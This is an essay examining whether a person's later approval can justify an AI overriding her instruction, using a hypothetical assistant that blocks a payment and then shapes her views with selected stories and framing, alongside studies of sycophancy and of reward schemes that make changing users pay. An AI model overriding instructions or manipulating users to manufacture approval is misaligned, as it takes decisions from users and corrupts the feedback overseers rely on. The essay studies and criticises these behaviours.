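Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting afterwards to various things he does. If this is treated as an ordinary change of mind, any sensible rule for choosing between a victim's earlier and later opinions would favour the earlier one. Chwang recognises that children raised by a cult from birth never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing bypasses the person's own reasoning, whereas the man whom an officer holds back from Mill's bridge still has to think about it and decide whether he minds.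 The same distinction applies to prior consent. If a surgeon brainwashes a patient into signing a form, the signature doesn't permit the operation.

That deals with the mad scientist but not the AI. In variant (c) the woman reasons the whole time. She reads the stories, compares them with her brother's plans, and draws the conclusion that most people would draw from a winter of bankruptcy stories. Because the AI picked the stories, it could determine her conclusion without bypassing her reasoning. Chwang admits that he leaves the line between good and bad routes "nebulous", and it is unclear which side selective evidence falls on.

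Chwang's comparison with prior consent also leaves out a difference in timing. A surgeon has to get a signature before she operates, and if she fails, there is no operation. An AI that has already blocked the payment can keep seeking the woman's approval for as long as she uses it, and it has a reason to do so if its makers have told it that her eventual approval will excuse the block.

### Parents, teachers and a clown

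Parents do something similar in almost any successful upbringing. They restrict children in ways the children later appreciate because of values the same parents instilled. Chwang credits this point to Haley Richmond, who wrote about consent in education in 1998. Correcting the rosy memories that worry Peter Gardner would not remove this problem, because an adult with a perfect memory would still judge her schooling by standards she acquired there.

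Nobody concludes that bringing up children is wrong, and Chwang says that normal child rearing is surely not cheating, but it is harder to say why. Rawls thinks that methods of education must respect the same limits as paternalism, and his conditions help here. Small children have not yet developed their reason, so others may decide for them. They have few settled aims, so parents should go by what a child will want whatever else he turns out to want. This is a good defence of making a child learn to read, whether or not he later thanks anyone, but a weaker defence of training him for one particular way of life.

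Howard retells the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an elderly clown of the Fratellini family, who explained on French television why good young clowns had become rare. When he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The son seems to approve completely. He knew what his father had done and why, and he built a career on it. Most people will still think the father acted monstrously.

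Howard's explanation relies on Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences, which starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. When someone's options shrink, her preferences may shift, without her noticing, towards what she can still have. Whatever the father thinks of clowning, he has to admit that breaking his son's legs will shrink the boy's options, since he is doing it to make him a clown and nothing else. He therefore can't tell whether the boy's later gladness will be love of the work or a way of coping with the injury, and coping with an injury does not justify the person who inflicted it.

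Elster's mechanism works without persuasion. Suppose the AI had blocked the payment and never mentioned it again. By March another tenant would have the building, and the woman could no longer save her brother's restaurant. It would hurt less to believe that she had never really wanted to save it.

Mill condemned polygamy among the Mormons but thought the state could not forcibly intervene, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, criticises him for treating their consent as decisive without asking about the conditions in which they had formed their will. Enoch doesn't say that Mill reached the wrong conclusion. He argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has helped to cause them, and that this weakens the reasons against interfering. He draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because people's sovereignty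 still counts.

Enoch's criterion would separate the clown from a fox whose grapes were merely out of reach, but it is less useful for judging a single override. We can't tell whether injustice shaped the woman's gladness without first knowing whether the AI wronged her by blocking the payment, and we were relying on her gladness to decide that.

### Glad whichever way it goes

In the cases so far, something looks wrong with the later approval. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) found cases in which the approval is reasonable but still doesn't support the act. Her paper *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* starts with a common argument. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, which need not involve feeling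 happy.

The same reasoning would mislead a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby now. She should wait, even though if she has the baby, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference is entirely reasonable, even if the mother can see that her life would have gone much better otherwise.

Harman explains this by rejecting a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, it says that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse at judging by then, you should have that preference now. Something like it may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love, and that changes. The mother has a reason to be glad that this particular child exists, but the girl doesn't have that reason yet, so she can't rely on it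 now.

If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that, so she would later approve of whichever choice she made. Harman also answers the suggestion that we should choose whatever would make the person more glad, using the example of Mary, who has four children and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but if Mary had one, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable. She could only be mildly pleased about a sensible decision not to have it. Love produces stronger approval than prudence does, whichever choice was wiser. An AI that ranked its overrides by how grateful people were would make the same mistake.

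L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience generalises the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences and goals. Falling in love is an example. Someone facing such a choice cannot simply consult her preferences, because the choice will alter them. Losing one's savings may not be transformative in this sense. But a woman who gave everything to keep her brother in business and a woman who turned him down may well become rather different people, and either could later say she had chosen correctly.

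Paul also thinks people have a reason to make such choices themselves. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul writes that living authentically partly involves discovering what it is like to choose and to respond to what follows, even when the choice brings hardship. If that is right, blocking the payment keeps the woman from finding out who she would have become by paying, a loss that her later contentment, however great, does not reflect.

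### Proposals from the nudge debate

Economists and lawyers have met the same difficulty with nudges. A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. It is milder than an override, but its defenders also appeal to what people think afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test. On his reading, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given all the evidence, plenty of time and no lapses of reasoning.

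The test favours later selves, which would matter for the woman's savings. Pettigrew notes that if only the verdict of retired people counted, nudging the young into saving more would always be legitimate. The older person naturally approves, because she enjoys the money and her younger self went without it.

Pettigrew illustrates an objection that Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019 with an example. A man prefers to stay childless, but he knows from talking to parents that he would feel differently if he adopted. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is delighted that it did. The nudge passes the test, even though he didn't have the end it served until the nudge produced it.

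Sunstein separates three situations, which closely match the variants of the blocked payment. Some people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want, as telling the woman about the lease would in variant (a). Others have a self-control problem, like the guilty sister. In the remaining cases, people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it, so the test doesn't give a single answer. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein accepts that people may end up happy with, and even grateful for, a nudge they did not want, and that its designer cannot then claim to have only carried out their earlier wishes.

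For life-changing decisions, Paul and Sunstein (2025) suggest in *As Judged by Themselves* that it may be possible to settle the matter by asking which outcome gives the person more welfare, although they see serious difficulties in comparing such different lives. Perhaps this is the right way to choose between two lives that a person would endorse equally. But it gives up the consent defence, because the override is then justified by welfare.

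An obvious repair is to allow the nudge only if the person would agree to it both before and after. This protects the man who doesn't want children, but Pettigrew thinks it has problems of its own. No override could pass this test unless an idealised version of the person would have agreed, because the actual person has just refused.

Pettigrew's own approach builds on his account of how to make choices that will change one's values. That account combines what the person values at different times into one score. Invented numbers show how this might work for the blocked payment. Suppose that in October the woman rates sending the money at 10 and keeping it at 4. If the AI blocks the payment and wins her over, she will rate keeping the money at 9 in the spring. If the AI makes the payment, she will rate having paid at 8 in the spring. Counting October and spring equally, paying scores 18 and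 blocking scores 13, so the AI should pay. Blocking scores higher only if her spring ratings count more than six times as much as her October ratings.

This is better than asking only the later self, because it also counts the views of the woman who refused. But the result depends on the weights, and the AI can affect the scores. If it persuaded her to rate keeping the money at 15, blocking would beat paying by 19 to 18 with equal weights. Any method that adds up a person's attitudes therefore needs a separate rule for attitudes that someone else has instilled.

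Another proposal, from Howard, is that someone deciding for another person should ask both whether she would reasonably be glad if he acted and whether she would reasonably regret it if he did not. The Fratellini father fails this test, because a boy with sound legs would hardly have wished them broken. The test gives no answer for a deaf baby whose parents are considering cochlear implants, which give deaf people a degree of hearing, since the child would probably grow up glad either way. Howard concludes that the parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds, not that both choices are fine.

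In variant (a), Howard's method favours the block, since the woman would regret having paid for a restaurant that was about to close. It doesn't settle the devoted sister's case. The method also depends on regret that nobody observes, because it belongs to the path not taken, so an AI would be relying on its own guess. Harman also asks, without answering, whether there are acts that a person ought to do but would reasonably wish they hadn't done, because of an aversion the act itself creates. If such acts exist, even gladness on one path and regret on the other would support the wrong choice.

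### Which later approval should count?

These discussions suggest four tests for whether a person's later approval counts in favour of an override. She might have to approve by standards she held before the override, reach her approval through reasons, still approve after learning how her approval came about, or have been able to disapprove. The table applies these tests to five people who say they are glad.

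| Who approves | By prior standards | Through reasons | Survives learning its cause | Could have gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man stopped at the unsafe bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rawls's two converts | No | No, if the process bypassed reasoning | Probably | No |
| Adult glad of childhood piano lessons | Hardly, she had few | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The old clown | No | Partly | Yes | Probably not |
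| The woman in variant (c) | No | Yes | Unclear | No |

Judging an override by the person's prior standards avoids the circularity most directly, since the override cannot have produced standards that came before it. But this test ignores any later improvement in those standards. A man might drink heavily and see nothing wrong with it until his family forces him into treatment. A year later he understands what he was doing to his children. His old standards would condemn the treatment, and it seems perverse to let them decide. The test also favours whoever shaped the person first. If a sect raised a woman from infancy and someone took her out against her will, the test would judge her removal by the sect's standards.

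The requirement of reasons admits the drinker and excludes the mad scientist's victims. But it also admits the woman in variant (c), since she thought carefully about a misleading selection of stories. We could add that nobody may select the evidence in order to reach a given answer. That would help a good deal, though any adviser has to select something. The requirement also excludes too much, because a mother does not reason her way into loving her child, and most people acquire a taste for unfamiliar food by eating it. Paul argues that some experiences teach things that no argument could have taught beforehand.

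Telling the person how her approval came about is a practical test. The AI could show the woman every story it left out and explain why it put her balance at the top of each statement. If she then says that she no longer knows what she thinks, her approval did little to justify the override. A good rule would be that no AI may cite a user's approval until she has seen that record. But the old clown blessed his father even though he knew everything. The test detects only clumsy influence, because someone whose values have changed completely will not mind how they changed. Disclosure can also undermine sound approval. Pettigrew remarks that people who learn that someone wanted them to choose an option may pick another out of contrariness, and a user might withdraw her approval for the same reason.

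Whether approval could have gone the other way depends on whether the person would have objected to a mistaken override. The man at the bridge was in one sense certain to approve, because he didn't want to fall in the river, but he would have objected if the bridge had been safe. The woman in variant (c) would have approved of a bad block just as readily, which is where the 95 per cent figures came from. This test comes closest to the original complaint, and it doesn't rule out new values merely for being new, so a grateful piano pupil can pass it.

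It is difficult to apply because we need to know what a bad override would have been. For a bridge or a lease, that is a question of fact. In variant (b), where the disagreement is about whether a brother matters more than a pension, people who disagree about the payment will also disagree about which blocks are bad, so they have no agreed case for checking whether her approval depends on the block being good.

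Only the man at the bridge passes all four tests, and he already wanted to stay out of the river before anyone touched him. Similarly, the woman in variant (a) never wanted to pay for a restaurant that was about to close.

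## Can an AI be built to seek later approval without manufacturing it?

The tests for valid approval depend on how a person came to approve. An AI trained on approval usually lacks this information, because its training reduces each person's reaction to a number. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those ratings, and adjust the original model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. A system can raise its score by doing more of what people already value, or by changing what they value until they approve of what it does.

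### Three ways to spend a year

Suppose the makers of the woman's financial assistant score a year of its work from 0 to 100, once by her standards at the start of the year and once by her standards at the end. If the assistant only makes the payments she asks for and offers no opinions, it scores 70 both times.

Now suppose the assistant manipulates her by showing her frightening stories about pensioners who ran out of money and keeping her account balance in view, until she cares much more about her savings than about her brother. The year scores 30 by her old standards, because she would have hated what the assistant was doing to her, and 95 by her new ones.

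Suppose instead that the assistant teaches her to read a set of accounts, explains what her pension will buy, gives her the best arguments for and against lending to family, and lets her argue back. She finds this tedious and rather insulting, so the teaching also scores 30 by her old standards. By the end of the year she understands money far better, her priorities have shifted, and she gives the teaching 95.

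A rule that counts only her later score ranks both teaching and manipulation above leaving her alone, and a rule that counts only her earlier score ranks both below it. Adding the scores gives 140 for leaving her alone and 125 for either alternative. Both alternatives overtake leaving her alone once the later score counts more than 1.6 times as much as the earlier one. Pettigrew's weighted sum is a formula of this kind, and a more sophisticated formula based on these two scores couldn't distinguish teaching from manipulation either, because both have the same scores.

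Real cases will rarely match so exactly. Many people enjoy learning from the start, and their earlier scores would reflect this. The problem lies with lessons that people resent until they have learned them, which is also where an appeal to later approval is most tempting.

### What people give high marks to

Whether approval training goes wrong depends partly on what people reward. Most experiments have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants used an AI to think through personal conflicts, some in imagined cases and others in live chats. They rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. The sycophantic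 model also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

People choose such models even after trying others. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

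People like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to personal and work conflicts, and the replies ranged from critical to extravagantly flattering. Ratings rose with moderate validation and mostly fell once the replies became sycophantic. This is only partly reassuring, because a system trained on such ratings would learn to stop just short of the point where people notice the flattery.

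Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly, one to flatter strongly, and one given no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accurate version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the uninstructed one 60 per cent, and the strong flatterer 9 per cent. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strong flatterer, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the uninstructed version.

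Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed version, perhaps because the uninstructed version was already sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views about 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or its tone.

These experiments show people rewarding an AI that pleases them, but not an AI changing what pleases them. Naveed and Fain's participants revised their opinion ratings in about 37 per cent of discussions, and the frequency did not differ significantly between the four versions. Discussions averaged fewer than four exchanges, which is probably too few to change anyone's standards much.

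*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week of December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really hers, or acting against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

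Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings differed by type of harm. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written for them, and often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations were rated below average. Other users had adopted false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories. Most of them kept those beliefs, and their conversations were rated above average.

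The scoring example would lead us to expect this split. The people who sent the messages still knew how they talk to their families and could see that the messages did not fit, while those who took on a false belief were judging the AI by that belief. The evidence has gaps, though. A thumbs up covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different one. The researchers could also see regret only if the user expressed it in the same chat, so they would have missed someone who regretted a message a month later and never told the AI.

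Users' ratings are also only part of what shapes a model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the groups grew. So this preference model did not reward such replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

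### Eight ways to score an AI that changes people

If raw approval is a poor target, there may be a better formula. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) is the most systematic search for one. Researchers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions the AI can take, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. In this model, the reward function represents what the person wants and never changes.

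Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of reaching world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change the person as well as the world. Each step can then be scored from any of her possible cognitive states, and someone has to decide which one counts.

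In their main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores seeing the theories at −100 and the AI doing nothing at 10. Once the theories have drawn him in, he scores seeing them at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the AI tries to maximise Bob's total score, with each step scored by how he feels at the time. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns −100 and then 100, a total of 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he hates the idea at the start.

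Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two reward functions where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If an AI can get the changed person to give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever would, and it plans far enough ahead, it will always do better by changing her. This applies to the woman who gives 95 after a year of manipulation and 70 if left alone, provided the change lasts.

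They compared eight notions of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with someone like Bob.

| Notion | Whose standards score the AI | What it does to Bob, starting from his natural state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Shows him the theories | Makes influence pay over time |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Shows him the theories, even with only one step to act | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
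| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he wanted at first |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop further than he would have anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
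| Myopic reward | Bob's at this moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Needs a moral decision before it can start |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's conduct at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

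Final reward most closely matches the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. By then, the model may have flattered them or hidden something from them.

Under initial reward, an AI is scored by Bob's starting standards, so it gains nothing by changing them. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it leads the AI to keep him one and to pull him back whenever he begins to recover.

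Judging by a person's starting standards can even favour changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. By his starting standards, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every day of it −10.

ParetoUD avoids all of this by requiring unanimity, but it would also forbid teaching the woman about money, because by her October standards she would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight notions either allows influence people would not want or is too cautious to be much use.

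Carroll and colleagues then described a case with a different story but the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she scores nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired again. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone therefore can't get both answers from one general formula based on their scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that even Diana's case is arguable, since she may just want some peace.

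A critic could reply that the model leaves out relevant facts, for instance that the conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could ever get every relevant fact into the scores. Still, the critic seems right to look to those facts, because if the scores can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, the AI needs another kind of information.

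### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model to try to supply some of that information. They think that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing, and that a useful AI can't avoid shaping what people want. So they let the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. They also track her beliefs separately from her preferences.

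One of these constraints, "reflective endorsement", limits how dissatisfied the person can be when she looks back on the period with the preferences she has at the end of it. It is written D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is everything that happened over the period, θ_T is her final preferences, D measures her dissatisfaction, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Taken alone, this makes the circularity worse. Suppose we measure the woman's dissatisfaction as the distance of her final score from 100 and tolerate 10 points. A year of manipulation passes with 5 points of dissatisfaction, while a year of leaving her alone fails with 30. The assistant that respected her would be breaking the rule, and it could comply by manipulating her. Rawls's two converts would also count as successful alignment.

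Kanwal and Tran also use a constraint they call bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences. At each step, the gap between the person's expected preferences under the AI's plan and under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, must stay below a maximum. The sum of the gaps across all steps must also stay within a budget.

This breaks part of the circle, because the AI's persuasion cannot alter the baseline. An AI could no longer win approval for anything at all by changing a person without limit. But a budget measures only how much a person changes. If teaching and manipulation leave the woman with the same new priorities, they use up the same amount of it, so any budget small enough to stop one stops the other. A small budget may also be all a manipulator needs, since a woman already torn between her brother and her pension will change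 sides after a slight push.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. A woman the AI had taught well would then differ little from a good tutor's pupil, while one it had frightened into saving might differ a lot. This baseline would often give the right answer. But the designers would have decided what good influence looks like when they chose the tutor, and the formula would only apply that decision.

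Of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, the one on facts helps most with manipulation. It requires that the AI not increase, on average, the errors in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. In variant (c), every story the AI picked may have been true, but after a winter of them the woman would probably overestimate how often restaurants fail, and this rule would count that as an error. Good teaching would bring her estimate closer to the truth, so the rule separates teaching from manipulation without using her approval.

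The rule can't catch everything. Opening each statement with her balance gives the woman no false information, but it may gradually change what she cares about. Kanwal and Tran apply the rule only to factual error, not to moral disagreement, so an AI that made a devoted sister care less about her brother while keeping her perfectly informed would pass. It might even do well on their constraint of inner coherence, which penalises lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, because a sister who has stopped worrying about her brother has one fewer conflict.

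Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline, the budget and the other limits reflect moral choices, which they leave open. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. Their constraints narrow the ways an AI could manufacture approval, but don't establish that the remaining approval is sound.

### How people want to be changed

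Another way to find out which influences are acceptable is to ask the person in advance. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that most AI systems ignore. Meta-preferences are much like Frankfurt's higher-order desires, such as the guilty sister's wish that she could say no to her brother. Preference-change preferences concern how one's preferences form. Someone may be happy to become more careful with money through experience or argument, but object to hidden pressure that has the same effect.

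Franklin and colleagues use these ideas to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argued that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have a preference if they don't know what caused it. Learning and deliberate self-improvement pass this test, but induced addiction doesn't.

In the scoring example, the woman could have told the assistant in October that it may argue with her freely, so long as it shows her both sides. Teaching could then be distinguished from manipulation by a standard she had set before the assistant influenced her. Similarly, Diana might tell her trainer on a good day to ignore her grumbling on bad ones, but Bob in his natural state would never ask anyone to draw him into conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues list as a gap in their model that it has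 no direct way to express a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another.

The woman has to answer before the influence starts, or the AI could change her answer too. But people will fail to foresee some methods of influence. If she has agreed in advance to a kind of influence, that agreement provides most of the justification, and her approval at the end of the year is useful mainly as a check that the assistant kept to the terms.

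In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Hal Ashton accept that an AI can sometimes aim at what a person would want if she were better informed. This works when her preferences change because she has learned something. It gives no guidance when her values themselves change, whether through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones.

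Tan and colleagues propose that developers train a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what a person values. It helps her make hard choices in an informed way without pretending to know which option is best, and it lets her values grow through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them. Developers would train it on people's judgements about how an assistant ought to behave. Tan and colleagues think existing methods already do this to some extent, since raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

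This changes who does the judging. A rater who sees a record of the year's conversations can call the frightening stories manipulative, even if the woman who received them is delighted. Her approval no longer settles the matter, so the assistant gains less by producing it. Raters can still make mistakes. They need to see the whole record, because each story might look harmless on its own, and they have to recognize manipulation. Tan and colleagues say that the line between legitimate and illegitimate changes of value remains hard to draw.

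### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic already publishes standards of this sort in its 2026 constitution for Claude. The company accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and has no interest in learning to write it. Anthropic also tells Claude that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Both passages restrain the model, and neither lets it override a user's instruction on the ground that she would endorse this on reflection.

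OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version of its rules for model behaviour, it wanted models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it explained that models should follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them, and should not set out to benefit humanity on their own initiative. One of its reasons was human autonomy. The version that OpenAI reorganised in October 2026 still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which allows for exceptions such as the payment with an extra zero. Treating a forecast of the woman's gratitude as a clearer signal than what she has just typed would go much further.

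Like Kanwal and Tran's test, Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement doesn't specify when the person reflects. Sharma and colleagues describe users who brought nearly every decision to Claude, some of whom said they could no longer think for themselves. Such a user might sincerely endorse her reliance, perhaps after talking it over with the model. Asking what she would have endorsed before she relied on Claude avoids that problem, but she would then be judging a way of life she had never tried.

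## How reliably can consent or later approval be predicted?

Each defence of the blocked payment depends on a prediction about the woman and fails if that prediction is false, even if one accepts its moral premise. The best evidence about such predictions comes from psychiatry, because hospitals detain and medicate people who have refused, and researchers have later asked them what they think of it. Many psychiatrists expected patients to be grateful afterwards, and one of them, Alan Stone, called this justification for involuntary treatment the "thank you" theory.

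### What detained patients think afterwards

William Gardner, Charles Lidz and colleagues tested the theory in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999). They interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third were being held under emergency powers. About a month after discharge, the researchers asked 270 of them the same questions again. Of the 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said at admission that they needed it now said they had not.

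So 52 per cent of the doubters changed their minds. But 41 per cent had agreed to come in despite their doubts, and these patients were more likely to do so. Among the doubters held by law, 61 per cent still thought a month after leaving that they had not needed to be in hospital, so a doctor who predicted later approval from each of them would have been wrong more often than right. These patients most resemble the woman with the restaurant, since someone had acted against their refusal.

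*Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission* (Katsakou and Priebe, 2006) reviewed 18 studies and found that between 33 and 81 per cent of involuntary patients looked back on the admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial. Some of that range comes from asking different questions after different delays. Two larger projects that began in 2003 avoided this by using one scale, from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and counting anyone above 5 as approving.

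One study of involuntary psychiatric admission covered eleven European countries. After one month, 55 per cent of patients approved of their admission, and after three months 63 per cent did. The three-month figure ranged from 46 per cent at the Swedish site to 86 per cent at the Italian one, and differences in patients' sex, diagnosis and symptoms could not explain the gaps. Approval tended to be higher in countries with stronger legal safeguards for patients, but the association was loose.

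McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, reanalysed data from ten of these countries to see whether patients' treatment on the ward made a difference to later approval. Of the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent approved of the admission three months later, against 64.6 per cent of the others. The gap remained after they allowed for country, sex, diagnosis and severity of symptoms. They found no such gap for seclusion or physical restraint. Forced medication may not have caused the whole gap, because staff presumably use it most on the patients who object most. Still, later approval seems to depend partly on how the people in charge carry out the override and on the system they work in, so a forecaster would need to know more than the person's history. Even with every message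 the woman ever sent, an AI would have to predict how its makers would treat her complaint.

The other project followed patients in 22 English hospitals for a year. In 20 of those hospitals, 45 per cent approved after one month and 50 per cent after three, but across all 22 only 40 per cent of those still taking part approved after a year. In a smaller group of 68 people whom researchers interviewed again a year after an involuntary stay, the share who called the admission necessary fell from 72 to 60 per cent. About a third had changed their minds, most of them towards a less favourable view. A prediction that someone will approve later is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when.

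Alan Wertheimer, a philosopher whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thought that if a reasonable number of patients later approve, this may be evidence that imposing the treatment was reasonable. In his view, later consent suggests that the earlier refusal deserved less weight to begin with, though it doesn't cancel that refusal. But if four in ten detained doubters change their minds, then at most four in ten of their refusals deserved less weight, and we can't tell from the figure which ones.

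### Necessary, welcome, and acceptable next time

Someone can believe an admission was right or needed and still resent it, as Dax Cowart resented the treatment that saved his life. Patients in Gardner and colleagues' study felt as coerced after discharge as before it. They thought the process no fairer and felt no better about the admission. Gardner and colleagues concluded that patients had not merely cheered up, since a better mood should have improved all their answers. They also found the name "thank you" theory somewhat misleading, because they saw little sign of gratitude even in patients who now believed they had needed the hospital.

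For *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu questioned 131 involuntary patients as they left hospital. About 62 per cent said the stay had been necessary and 58 per cent felt relieved about it, but only 37 per cent were pleased. A prediction that most of these patients would approve would therefore be right if approval meant thinking the stay necessary or feeling relieved about it, but wrong if it meant being pleased.

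Fewer researchers have asked whether people would accept the same treatment again. *Autonomy and the Right to Refuse Treatment* (Schwartz, Vingiano and Perez, 1988) studied 24 patients whom hospital staff had medicated against their will. At discharge, 17 said that staff had been right to override their refusal and should do so again if necessary. Such approval is stronger than being glad of the treatment and closer to consent, though it most resembles prior consent to a future override.

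Schwartz and colleagues describe the patients who went on disapproving as highly grandiose, in denial to a psychotic degree and slow to respond to treatment. That may well be accurate, but a doctor who takes approval as a sign of recovery and disapproval as a symptom will take every patient's response as support for the override. An AI could make the same mistake by treating the woman's thanks as feedback and her anger as a sign of financial illiteracy.

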